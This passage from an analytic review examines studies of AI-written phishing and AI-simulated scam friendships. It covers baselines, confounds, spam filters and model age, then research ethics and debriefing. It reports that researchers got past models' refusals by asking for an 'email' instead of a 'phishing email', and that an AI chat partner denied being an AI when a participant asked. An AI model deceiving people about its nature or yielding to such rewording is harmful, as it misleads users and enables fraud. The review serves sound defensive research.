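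Without such data, researchers can at least report how much the later steps would have to change to cancel their result. At Braunschweig, the ratio of 1.8 would disappear if people who clicked on tailored emails were 44% less likely to lose money than people who clicked on generic ones. That difference is large but plausible, since at the American university a change of pretext alone lowered the share of clickers who entered data by 55%, from half for the supervisor's request to 23% for the job offer.

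## Do participants and comparisons resemble the real world?

AI-tailored emails drew clicks from 54% of the recruits in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, but from only 10.4% of the employees whom Czybik and colleagues tested at Braunschweig. In both experiments, language models researched each target and wrote an individual email. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% interval for the recruits starts at 35%. But the two teams tested different people, told them different things beforehand and made them different offers. Any of these differences could change the click rate even if the AI were equally capable.

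| | Recruits (54%) | Employees (10.4%) | Who would click more as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Volunteers with a small reward | Staff who could not decline | Unclear |
| What they expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing test | Recruits |
| Email accounts | Addresses people had just supplied | Addresses collected from the web, some perhaps unused | Probably recruits |
| What the AI started with | Name, university and field | Email address only | Recruits |
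| Model that wrote the emails | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A version of Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 | Probably recruits |
| Usual offer | Research work | Conferences, collaborations, seminars | Unclear |
| Recipients of AI-tailored emails | 26 | 3,177 | Neither, but the smaller group gives a much less precise rate |

Both teams tested human writers, which helps separate some of these influences. Among the recruits, a single email that experts wrote for everyone did as well as the emails the AI wrote for each person, so neither a rich profile nor a strong model was necessary to reach 54%. At Braunschweig, a human with the same web pages and list of senders reached 24.2%, or 2.3 times the AI's rate, so weak AI emails probably explain part of the gap between the two studies.

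The remaining difference, between 24.2% and 54%, is a factor of 2.2. Humans wrote both sets of emails, so the difference reflects the participants, their expectations, the offers and the individual writers. All of these changed at once, so the two experiments can't show how much each contributed.

It isn't even clear whether recruitment raises or lowers click rates, since people who have joined a study may be on their guard or may be cooperative. The recruits had agreed to receive emails that drew on their background, so an email from a stranger about their research was roughly what they had signed up for. But only 12% clicked on the control email. The older volunteers in Heiding and Lermen's study also knew they were taking part in research about emails, and they clicked on 4.5% of the messages, so volunteering alone evidently doesn't produce a rate above 50%. To measure its effect, researchers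 would have to send the same emails to volunteers and to unsuspecting people from the same population, which none of these teams did.

### How much depends on the lure

An email's pretext can affect its click rate more than anything else in the table. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight rounds of phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, a hospital network with almost 20,000 employees. The hospital used ten different emails to evaluate its anti-phishing training, which lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. None of the emails was part of a test of AI. An email about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy drew 30.8%. That is a 17-fold difference within one workforce, compared with a fivefold difference between the two AI experiments.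 An email about enrolling for benefits, a subject similar to vacation policy, drew only 7.6%.

Such variation is a serious problem for any experiment that represents each condition with one or two emails. In 31 of the 45 possible pairs of Ho and colleagues' ten lures, the better lure got at least 1.8 times as many clicks as the weaker one; 1.8 is the ratio found between tailored and generic emails at Braunschweig. A researcher who labelled one email in each pair "AI" and the other "baseline" would often have found a large effect of AI where none existed. If lures generally vary as much as these ten, a team choosing lures independently for each condition would need roughly 40 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.8.

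The Braunschweig result depends less on any single AI-written email, because the AI wrote thousands of different emails on a range of subjects. But the study compared them with only two generic emails, and a better or worse pair could have changed the ratio considerably.

The hospital was not unusual. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports on monthly tests of about 1,300 employees at 20 European companies during 2024. Across the 31 email templates, the share of recipients who clicked, downloaded a file or submitted data ranged from 0% to 36.0%. The highest rate came from a template sent to fewer than 100 people, which told them that a colleague had mentioned them in Jira, a project-tracking program. Among templates that reached at least a third of the staff, the rates still ranged from 0.6% to 10.8%.

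Researchers can't remove this variation by matching emails on a few general features. Two of Tóth and colleagues' templates addressed recipients personally, seemed to come from inside the company and appealed to the wish to help. The one that asked for a quick approval succeeded with 10.6% of recipients, while the one that asked "Can you assist me with this?" succeeded with 0.8%.

A better method is to have the AI and the human write about the same subject, as *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* did. In that study, the subject affected clicks far more than whether an AI or a human wrote the email. This method suits tests of writing skill, but it suits tests of tailoring less well, because choosing a subject for each target is part of what the AI does. To test tailoring, both the AI and the human need to write many emails on subjects they choose themselves.

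### What a warning changes

The briefing at Braunschweig told employees to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links, even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. Staff who had not been warned would probably have clicked more.

Baillon and colleagues' experiment at the Dutch ministry gives a rough idea of how much more. About a third of the control group clicked. The click rate was 7 percentage points lower among employees who had received emails about phishing, and 9 points lower among those who had received an earlier fake email and an explanation. One division posted a notice about the fake email that the control group could also read. When they exclude that division, Baillon and colleagues estimate reductions of 8 to 12 points.

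These cuts range from a fifth to somewhat more than a third. If the Braunschweig briefing had a similar proportional effect, unwarned employees would have clicked on about 13% to 17% of the AI-tailored emails and 31% to 39% of the hand-tailored ones. The lack of a warning could account for much of the remaining gap between the two experiments' click rates on human-written emails, but not for the whole gap between 10.4% and 54%. This estimate is crude because informing people about phishing is different from telling them they will be tested.

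Warning participants can also distort a study's comparison between phishing and genuine emails. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to role-play dealing with 50 emails, some of them phishing, and told only half the participants that the study was about phishing. The informed half took longer and handled the phishing emails better. They were better at telling phishing from genuine emails, not simply more suspicious of every message. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* (2012) reports the same result, but it comes from an overlapping team and may describe the same sessions, so it adds little independent support.

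If a warning makes people look more carefully, it should help most with emails that contain something to notice, such as a spelling mistake. Suppose people click on 10% of crude emails and 20% of fluent ones without a warning, and on 5% and 15% with one. The difference is still 10 percentage points, but the ratio has risen from 2 to 3. A test that warns participants can therefore understate click rates while overstating the ratio between them. Parsons and colleagues used role-play and no AI-written emails, so this remains a plausible risk that nobody has measured in real inboxes.

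Warnings can also affect later stopping points. Of the people at the ministry who clicked, 68% in the control group then gave a password, compared with 58% of those who had received the earlier fake email.

Employees who are tested repeatedly may come to expect tests without a specific warning. In Tóth and colleagues' study, the lures' success rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter. They attribute the fall to the compulsory training that followed each failure, but accept that knowing about the tests may have made people more cautious. Every employee was in the training programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The lures also changed from month to month, so weaker lures could have contributed to the fall. Training had only a small effect in the hospital's randomised experiment, which is a reason to doubt that it explains the fall, though the hospital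 let people close the training page and the companies did not.

Results from new employees also suggest that experience matters. During hiring periods, they made up less than 10% of the companies' workforce but about 25% of those who fell for a test, so they were at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for one. Some of them probably didn't yet know what a normal email from their employer looked like. A click rate therefore depends partly on how long people have worked somewhere and how often their employer tests them. Researchers can keep this from biasing an uplift estimate by randomly assigning both kinds of email in the same period, but they can't assume that the click rates will hold at another workplace.

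### Getting past the filter

In most workplace tests, the security team exempts the test emails from filtering, but a criminal's emails have to get past the filter. At UC San Diego Health, staff twice set up this exemption incorrectly for one group, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of the test emails sent to that group. At the American university in the lateral phishing study, automatic filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934, or about 5%. The count of missed attempts excludes those that nobody noticed.

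If only 5% of the AI-written emails in that study had arrived, a 12.2% click rate on delivered emails would have been a 0.6% click rate on emails sent. But AI may also change how many arrive, since the Braunschweig filter flagged almost none of the researchers' emails. That result may be consistent with the hospital's, because filters check the sender's record, the link and the number of identical messages as well as the wording, and a tailored campaign has fewer identical messages to detect.

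Exempting all emails from filtering may therefore make AI's advantage over mass mail look smaller than it is. Suppose a filter stopped half the generic emails at Braunschweig and none of the tailored ones. The ratio of 1.8 among delivered emails would be 3.6 among all emails sent. Heiding and colleagues' toned-down control email may have biased their result in the same way.

Small experiments also avoid problems that a large campaign would have. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten to stay clear of spam filters. They cite marketers' advice to send no more than about 100 emails from one domain. A criminal who followed this advice would need a new domain, at about $1, for every 100 or so emails. The cost is minor, but so many new domains could attract attention.

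Filters may improve as well. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were. It flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would be usable. The true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 18%, and few offices would accept losing even 5% of their genuine emails.

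Security software can also create clicks. Microsoft's system opened links in some of the hospital's test emails to check them, so Ho and colleagues had to remove those visits from the data. Without this correction, a team would count automated visits as mistakes made by people. If the system checked one kind of email more often than the other, the error would also bias the measured uplift.

### Which baseline answers which question

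The same AI emails can show a large uplift, none or a negative one, depending on the baseline. The table's rates are based on delivered emails for Braunschweig and sent emails for the other two studies. Braunschweig's generic rates cover only people with public information, as in the earlier like-for-like comparison.

| AI emails | Baseline | AI | Baseline rate | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
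| Heiding and colleagues | Toned-down spam | 54% | 12% | +42 | 4.7 |
| | Experts' shared email | 54% | 54% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, human-written | 10.4% | 4.9% | +5.4 | 2.1 |
| | Generic, AI-written | 10.4% | 6.8% | +3.6 | 1.5 |
| | Tailored by hand | 10.4% | 24.2% | −13.9 | 0.4 |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | Professional writing on the same subjects | 12.2% | 10.9% | +1.2 | 1.1 |

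The right baseline depends on the question. An employer or email provider may want to know what would happen if gangs that now send the same message to thousands of people started tailoring it to each recipient. The generic emails at Braunschweig are the best baseline for this question, and together they give a ratio of 1.8. An estimate for a real campaign would also have to account for the emails that filters stop.

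An AI developer may instead worry that its model turns beginners into capable fraudsters. The right baseline for that concern is an email that a beginner could produce with a search engine and free templates. None of the three experiments in the table includes this baseline. Heiding and colleagues' control email comes closest, because a beginner could copy existing spam. But a beginner could also copy something better, such as a standard password-reset scam, so the 42-point difference probably overstates what AI adds for someone who searches for examples first.

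For a skilled criminal, the obvious baseline is an expert who researches each target. The AI at Braunschweig did much worse than the expert, with a ratio of 0.4. The expert spent only seven minutes on each email, compared with about 34 when Heiding and colleagues tailored theirs by hand, so one who took longer might have widened the gap. Criminals can ignore a tool that doesn't help them, or use it for part of the work and correct the result, so a negative uplift doesn't mean that AI makes a skilled criminal less dangerous. It would be more useful to compare an expert with AI to the same expert without it.

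None of these experiments makes that comparison with individually researched emails on both sides. But the results from Heiding and colleagues' group with human help suggest that the main benefit would be speed. Checking and correcting an AI email took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds in their results, or 4 minutes 24 seconds in their cost model, both a small fraction of 34 minutes.

Counting clicks per hour instead of per email reverses the Braunschweig result. The expert got about two clicks per hour of work, while the software got about eight per hour of running time, with almost no human labour. The AI got 0.4 times as many clicks as the expert per email, but nearly 4 times as many per hour. The per-email figure matters more to a criminal who wants one particular executive's password, while the hourly figure matters more to one who would accept any employee's.

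A developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to compare it with the models criminals can already use. Suppose emails written by the new model would get clicks from 15% of recipients, those written by a freely downloadable model 13%, and generic spam 5%. Releasing the new model would raise the click rate criminals could achieve by at most 2 percentage points, although a comparison with spam would show a 10-point increase. Withholding it would prevent at most that 2-point increase, and only until an equally good model became available elsewhere.

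### Old models and new ones

The models in these experiments are several generations behind those of late 2026. GPT-4, which wrote the emails in the lateral phishing study, came out in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and Phi-4 in December 2024. Heiding and colleagues' journal article appeared more than a year after their experiment. Ethical approval, recruitment and peer review can easily take longer than a developer takes to replace its leading model.

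The old results establish a minimum level of ability. A model from 2024 could research strangers and write emails with links that many of them clicked, and newer models can presumably do so at least as well. Newer commercial models may refuse more requests, but criminals can keep using the models from Braunschweig indefinitely because anyone can download and run them. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues could get around most models' refusals by asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email".

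A minimum level of ability does not guarantee a minimum click rate, however. A stronger model could get fewer clicks in 2026 than a weaker one did in 2024, because filters will change and people may learn to distrust flattering invitations that mention their work. The Braunschweig employees may have learned to distrust password resets in the same way.

The experiments also can't show how much better newer models are. Heiding and colleagues report that they would have left 71% of the AI's emails unchanged in 2024, compared with 25% in 2023. But the 2023 figures are all multiples of 25%, which suggests they came from as few as four emails. The researchers also judged the quality of the emails themselves.

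One person working for seven minutes per email is too little to establish an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, which is how Czybik and colleagues describe their hand-tailored emails. The share of people who open the email is a firmer limit. In the lateral phishing study only half did, so better text below the same subject line could have raised the click rate from about 12% to at most 50%. As models approach such limits, click tests will become less sensitive to progress, even if AI keeps getting better at the conversation that follows.

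Baselines also become outdated. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed already used ChatGPT daily, so a human writing without AI no longer represents how such gangs work. An old comparison between AI and no AI is weak evidence of what a developer's next model would add.

Researchers could address both problems by including an older model in each new test. They would randomly assign people from the same workforce to receive emails from the old or new model during the same weeks, and give both models the same search tools and list of senders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 10.4% to 15%, they would need about 820 people per model, which a large employer could easily provide. The difference between the groups would measure how much the model had improved. If the researchers returned to the workplace where the old model was first tested,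 the change in that model's click rate would also give a rough idea of how much warier people had become.

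## What debriefing repairs and what review should require

Researchers who deceive people usually rely on debriefing to repair the effects. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* lists four purposes for debriefing: correcting false beliefs, relieving distress, justifying the deception to the people deceived, and letting them withdraw their data. The article adds that debriefing cannot undo deception, because nobody can consent to being deceived after it has happened. Researchers can test whether debriefing at least restores people's mood and beliefs, but few have.

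### Distress and false beliefs after the truth comes out

Much of the evidence comes from Cyberball, a computer game that psychologists use to make people feel excluded. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) reviewed 39 Cyberball papers published in 2021. Of these, 33 either did not mention a debriefing or gave no details of one. None of the 39 reported whether a debriefing had worked.

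Miketta and Friese then ran two experiments with 177 students in total. Each student played a ball-tossing game with two other players, who were really a computer program. The program shared the ball fairly with some students and stopped throwing it to others after two turns. Half the students described their mood before the debriefing and half after it. The debriefing explained that the other players did not exist and that students had been excluded at random. Every student in the first experiment confirmed that they understood this.

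Across both experiments, the excluded students' negative mood was higher than the included students' by 0.77 standard deviations before the debriefing and 0.67 after it. Their positive mood was lower by 0.65 both times. The debriefing clearly did not restore the excluded students' mood, but it may have helped a little. Excluded students who had heard the explanation felt better than those who had not by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with 95% intervals ranging from a slight worsening to an improvement of almost 0.7.

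In the second experiment, 52 of the 92 students answered a questionnaire after going home. The excluded students reported more lingering thoughts and bad feelings than the others, averaging 2.03 on a five-point scale compared with 1.61. Miketta and Friese write that the effects lasted for more than a day. The average reply came after 42 hours, but half the students replied within 11 hours, too early to show effects lasting that long. The follow-up also can't show how much the debriefing helped, because everyone had received it by then.

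Debriefing is harder in scam studies than in Cyberball studies, where students who were left out of a game learn that nobody really rejected them. After a simulated scam, the debriefing tells participants that they were fooled. Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler (2026), in *I didn’t know I would be this excited not to be scammed*, observed and interviewed 41 people in a scenario that included a simulated phishing attack. Those who fell for it had treated the email as a problem to solve, and felt good when they handed over their data. People like these have no distress to relieve until they learn what happened. Researchers still owe them the truth, but should expect the explanation to upset them.

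In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed employees of a manufacturing company that had sent fake phishing emails to more than 16,000 of its staff without warning. The 408 respondents answered a questionnaire immediately after clicking on the email or reporting it. Those who had clicked were more stressed and less confident about handling phishing than those who had reported it. Even so, participants generally thought such exercises were a good idea.

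The comparison does not show how much of the stress came from the exercise. People under heavy workloads may be more likely to click, which is why Schöps and colleagues also asked about stress on an average working day. Employees who reported the email saw a message congratulating them, which may have raised their confidence and so widened the gap with those who clicked. Only 5.4% of the employees who clicked or reported took part, and those who felt most ashamed may have closed the page.

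People can also keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. Miketta and Friese describe an earlier experiment in which participants received made-up scores on a test of social perceptiveness. Debriefing worked better when it told them that the test was fake as well as the score. Similarly, someone who learns only that a phishing email was fake may conclude that they are bad at spotting scams. The debriefing could add that the researchers designed the email to deceive people like them, and that one click is a poor measure of judgement.

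False beliefs are a particular concern in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments because the policies were real, whereas the funds and supplements in their other experiments were invented. Some participants changed their minds about the policies after an AI had used manipulative techniques on them. A compulsory quiz checked that participants understood the debriefing, but the Cyberball students' mood suggests that understanding may not be enough. The researchers can't tell whether participants changed their minds back, because they recorded final opinions before the debriefing and didn't ask again afterwards, which would have taken a few seconds.

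Researchers can also run experiments to compare ways of debriefing. McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, randomly assigned 11,943 participants in a deceptive online study to one of two kinds of debriefing, to see how many looked up further information. A large phishing test could use the same design to test which debriefing leaves people less stressed.

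### The friend who was not real

Gressel and colleagues' ethics board approved their week of chats as minimal-risk research, partly on the grounds that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who is writing to them. The participant who could not believe that a new friend wasn't real is a good test of that claim. During the week, this person became suspicious and asked whether the partner was using AI to reply. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the participant came to picture him as a programmer who worked from home, got bored and missed his parents. Another participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive".

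The study is comparable to everyday messaging only if everyday messaging includes the kind of scam the researchers were imitating. Strangers do lie in ordinary messages, and online friendships end, but most people who write to us are not following a scammer's plan for winning our trust, and we have not promised a university to talk to them for 15 minutes a day. Participants in a study also have more reason than usual to believe the answer to a direct question.

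None of this proves that the participant came to lasting harm. The same person wrote that they had really enjoyed the conversations, and disbelief is not necessarily distress. Gressel and colleagues recorded no distress events, but with only 32 people enrolled, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The safeguards they describe applied to the week of chats, whereas the participant lost the friend at the debriefing. Gressel and colleagues mention no later check on how people felt. The risk was probably low for most participants, but a phone call a few days later would have been much better evidence for that than the comparison with everyday messaging.

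### What the rules require

The Belmont Report sets out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. The report allows researchers to withhold information only if the research requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the plan for debriefing is adequate. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. Heiding and colleagues argue that all their participants benefited from advice on phishing and on cleaning up their online presence. That benefit is probably small, since the training at UC San Diego Health lowered click rates by only 1.7 percentage points. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research. It supports testing older people when the aim is to protect them, but not merely because a seniors' club is easy to recruit from.

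The Common Rule turns these principles into binding regulation for research that most US federal agencies conduct or fund. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), a review board may waive or alter the usual consent requirements if five conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research without it.
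- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give participants further relevant information afterwards.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations, so Gressel and colleagues' comparison with everyday messaging matters. The condition on participants' welfare is a reason to consider everyone the researchers involve, including the Indiana students whose names appeared on emails sent to their friends.

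Whether researchers need the waiver depends on what they want to know. The open survey in *Engineered Persuasion*, for example, could compare levels of personal detail but could not count real clicks. A board could therefore refuse a covert test of which details seem convincing and approve one that measures clicks. Even the open survey raised a question about third parties, because participants gave a coworker's first name, which the researchers passed to GPT-4o.

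A separate provision, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), exempts some harmless experiments from most of the Common Rule. It covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The interventions must be brief, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect participants to find them offensive or embarrassing. If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if the participants have authorised the deception.

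Small-stakes experiments come closest to qualifying for the exemption, since one of the regulation's examples is deciding how to divide a nominal sum of cash. A cover story alone would not be enough, because participants must know that the researchers may mislead them. Phishing tests fit less well because many people find it embarrassing to be caught, and because the exemption covers data from people's answers or from recordings, which may not include a server's log of clicks. Gressel and colleagues told participants that they could not disclose everything in advance, which is close to authorised deception, but their study involved a week of daily conversation, which is not brief.

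The Menlo Report, non-binding guidance published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to computer research. It adds respect for law and public interest, and advises researchers to consider everyone their work could affect, because a computer experiment can easily reach people who never took part. Czybik and colleagues cite it to justify testing employees without consent. They argue that the university would have sent phishing emails anyway and that a person checked every tailored one. These checks led them to remove four emails. Their argument justifies the emails better than the web searches used to tailor them, which were not part of the university's usual exercise.

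The American Psychological Association's code permits deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that researchers can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception no later than the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Miketta and Friese object that the code does not define harm. The code also leaves unclear whether psychologists must look for signs of harm or may wait for complaints. Many people who study scams are computer scientists, whom the code does not bind.

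The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even when it is already public, so it applied when Czybik and colleagues' software compiled profiles of about 4,000 employees from web pages. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using such data, and employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. Researchers who obtain someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month. Article 14 exempts them if telling people would seriously impair the research, provided that they protect people's interests in other ways. Meeting these requirements does not establish that a study has a good reason to deceive people.

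A test that ends at a harmless web page probably does not break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, because the ban requires actual or likely significant harm. Heiding and colleagues argue that AI phishing conflicts with at least three of the Act's prohibitions, including those on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and emotion recognition. A real fraud against older people could well break the rules on manipulation and vulnerability. The ban on emotion recognition does not apply, because it covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, in workplaces and education.

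The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It is less clear whether this would cover a research agent running on a commercial model such as Claude. Another exemption, for testing products before release, doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a developer can't assume it may test a persuasive system on the public.

### Who falls outside the rules

The Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research. A company that pays for its own experiments generally does not have to comply, though some areas, such as drug trials, have their own rules. Some states go further. Maryland requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, regardless of who pays. Google DeepMind submitted its manipulation experiments to the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics.

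University boards are internal too, so the main difference between them and company boards is their safeguards. Under the Common Rule, a board must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. University officials can't approve a federally funded study that the board has rejected, and the government can suspend funding. A company can decide how much power to give its own board. Independent chairs help, but outsiders also need to know whether the board can stop a study and how often it has done so.

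The Common Rule's definition of research excludes journalism about specific individuals. Reuters reporters helped Heiding and Lermen recruit and interview older people for a study that a review board had approved. If the reporters had sent the study's emails for a news story without academic partners, they would not have needed that approval.

Security vendors' exercises fall outside the rule because they count as training rather than research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A vendor that pools the results of many exercises and publishes the click rates comes closer to that definition, but the rule would still not apply without federal funding.

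Research at European universities can also fall outside formal ethics review. Neither TU Braunschweig nor the institute that ran the experiment there has a review board, and Czybik and colleagues describe this lack as common in Europe. They obtained approval from both institutions' data protection officers, the university's administration, and its staff council, an elected body that represents employees.

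The staff council and the administration insisted on warning employees in advance, although the researchers expected this to bias the results. The council also required anonymous click data so that nobody could face retaliation for clicking. But a staff council exists to protect employees, and can't be expected to judge whether two generic emails are an adequate baseline. A review board can consider both the protection of employees and the baseline, at least if one of its members understands statistics.

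### How the main studies protected participants

These tables compare five studies, first before and during the deception and then afterwards.

| Study | What participants heard beforehand | Who approved it | Stopping point | What researchers monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | They would receive targeted marketing emails | University review board | Click | Clicks |
| Heiding and Lermen | It was a behavioural study on emails | Review board | Click | Clicks |
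| Czybik and colleagues | A phishing exercise would take place in the coming weeks | Data protection officers, administration, staff council | Click | Clicks, without names |
| Gressel and colleagues | It was a study of online relationships, with some details undisclosed | Review board | Installing a harmless app | Signs of distress, through keyword alerts and twice-daily reading of chats |
| Akbulut and colleagues | They were testing an AI platform or helping civic groups | DeepMind's internal board | Giving up or staking part of a bonus | Conversations and choices |

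| Study | When the debriefing came | Were people who did not comply told? | Data | Attack tools and materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | After the study | Yes | Board checked that the study used no more personal data than necessary | Tool described and sample emails printed |
| Heiding and Lermen | Immediately after a click | No such debriefing described | No deletion described | Plan to release the code and prompts for testing models' safeguards |
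| Czybik and colleagues | On clicking, and for everyone a week after the last email | Yes | Addresses and profiles deleted | Code withheld, prompts published |
| Gressel and colleagues | At the end of the week | Yes | Participants could have their data deleted | Agent's code and the scam playbook withheld |
| Akbulut and colleagues | At the end of the session | Yes | Plan to publish the data | Testing protocols and materials published |

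The clearest gap in debriefing is in the study of older people. Heiding and Lermen sent everyone who clicked the link to a page explaining that they had taken part in a study, and several participants said they appreciated the lesson. But 96 of the 108 volunteers never clicked, and the paper describes no debriefing for them. One email offered free coffee at an invented charity event. A volunteer could have believed the event was real, not clicked, and never learned otherwise.

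Employees at Braunschweig all received an explanation but could not withdraw their data. Czybik and colleagues argue that withdrawal would have required records linking employees to their clicks, which the staff council had ruled out. They call this a compromise and warn others not to treat it as a template. As a partial solution, the landing page could perhaps have offered a button to delete the click without asking for a name, since each link already contained a random code. Deletions would have made the click rate less accurate, especially if people were more likely to delete clicks on one kind of email.

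### Standards for future studies

Most existing codes leave the details to the researchers and their review board. Researchers have proposed some of the more specific standards below and put others into practice. The rest come only from comparing the studies, and are labeled as such.

Researchers should have to justify their stopping point to the review board, because most of the email studies stop at a click and so can't show whether AI affects what people do next. They could learn more by using a fake login page that stores nothing, with little extra risk to anyone's account. This would deceive participants for longer and make the discovery more unpleasant, because typing in a password feels like a worse mistake than opening a link. If the research question is only whether AI writes more tempting emails, they can stop at the click.

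Miketta and Friese suggest screening out particularly vulnerable people and warning the others that something unpleasant may happen, without saying what. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for acute distress. But scammers look for lonely and trusting people, so strict screening excludes the people the research is meant to protect. Researchers can reasonably exclude people in acute distress from a week of simulated friendship while admitting those who are merely lonely, as long as someone monitors how they respond. Researchers can't screen people for a covert workplace test without revealing it, which is a reason to keep such tests short and mild.

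Long studies also need rules for stopping early. Gressel and colleagues had the most detailed rules. An alert of moderate concern would have paused both chats and led to a phone call the same day, with an offer to withdraw. A severe alert would have ended the session and sent the participant to campus counselling. Staff rehearsed a severe case before the study began. Such monitoring takes time and requires researchers to read private conversations as they happen.

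Signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm triggered the alerts, so they would probably have missed someone who was becoming happily attached to a fictitious person. The comparison suggests adding signs of attachment to the rules, such as a request to meet or a sharp rise in hours spent chatting. The added rules would end some of the conversations in which the AI was most successful, which would bias the compliance rate downwards. Researchers could limit this bias by applying the same rules to conversations with the human partners and reporting every early stop.

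Most of these studies already debrief everyone, and a review board should insist on it. Baillon and colleagues' debriefing at the Dutch ministry is a good model. They told all employees the purpose and design of the experiment, how they had protected personal details and where to send questions, and assured them that giving a password would have no consequences. The main drawback of debriefing is that people talk, so an early explanation can spoil the rest of the experiment. Researchers can wait until the last email has gone out, as Baillon and colleagues did, but someone who has just typed in a real password may need reassurance sooner.

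Researchers should also check on participants later. Miketta and Friese recommend measuring well-being after a study to see whether the debriefing worked. For a simulated relationship, a call after a few days and another after a month would cover the period when a participant might miss the simulated friend or feel foolish. After an email test, a short survey could ask whether participants now trust genuine messages from their employer less.

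Follow-up requires contact details, which conflicts with anonymity, and many people don't reply. At Braunschweig, only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a voluntary survey. A study with so few replies can't show that nobody was upset. Researchers could address both problems by contacting a random sample of everyone who received an email, whether or not they clicked, and putting more effort into reaching each person.

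A board should also refuse to allow deception in a study that can't answer its research question. Heiding and Lermen's study had no baseline, so deceiving 108 people revealed nothing about uplift. Gressel and colleagues had a baseline but only 22 participants. If the true compliance rates were 46% for the AI and 18% for the human, and each participant's two answers were unrelated, the researchers would have needed about 45 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 22, they had at best an even chance. Deceiving twice as many people may be easier to defend than deceiving 22 for an uncertain result. If a team can't recruit enough people, it can present the work as a pilot and ask the board to judge it by what a pilot can show.

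Several teams already restrict the release of attack tools. Czybik and colleagues withheld their code because it generates a tailored scam from an email address. They will share it with security institutions and academic partners under confidentiality agreements. But they published their prompts, and their models are free to download, so a competent programmer could rebuild much of the system. Gressel and colleagues withheld more, and will let verified researchers request the code. Heiding and Lermen plan to release their tests of models' safeguards, which would help developers find weaknesses but would also give scammers a list of requests to try.

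Secrecy about tools makes results harder to check, but it need not extend to anonymous results. The number of Gressel and colleagues' participants who installed both apps would not help anyone commit fraud, and with it readers could determine whether the study's main behavioural result is statistically significant. A sensible rule, again drawn only from the comparison, would be to restrict working attack software and require researchers to publish every count needed to repeat their statistical tests.

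Finally, companies that experiment on the public should submit to review by people they do not employ. DeepMind's independent chairs are a step in this direction. A company could use a university's board or hire an independent one, as drug companies routinely do. A hired board depends on its clients' fees, so the company should publish the board's decision and any conditions along with the results. Outside review would take time and might require sharing details of unreleased models, and some companies might respond by testing or publishing less. To reduce the delay, a board could approve a standard protocol for the company to reuse with each new model, with a new review whenever the deception, the participants or the stopping point changed.
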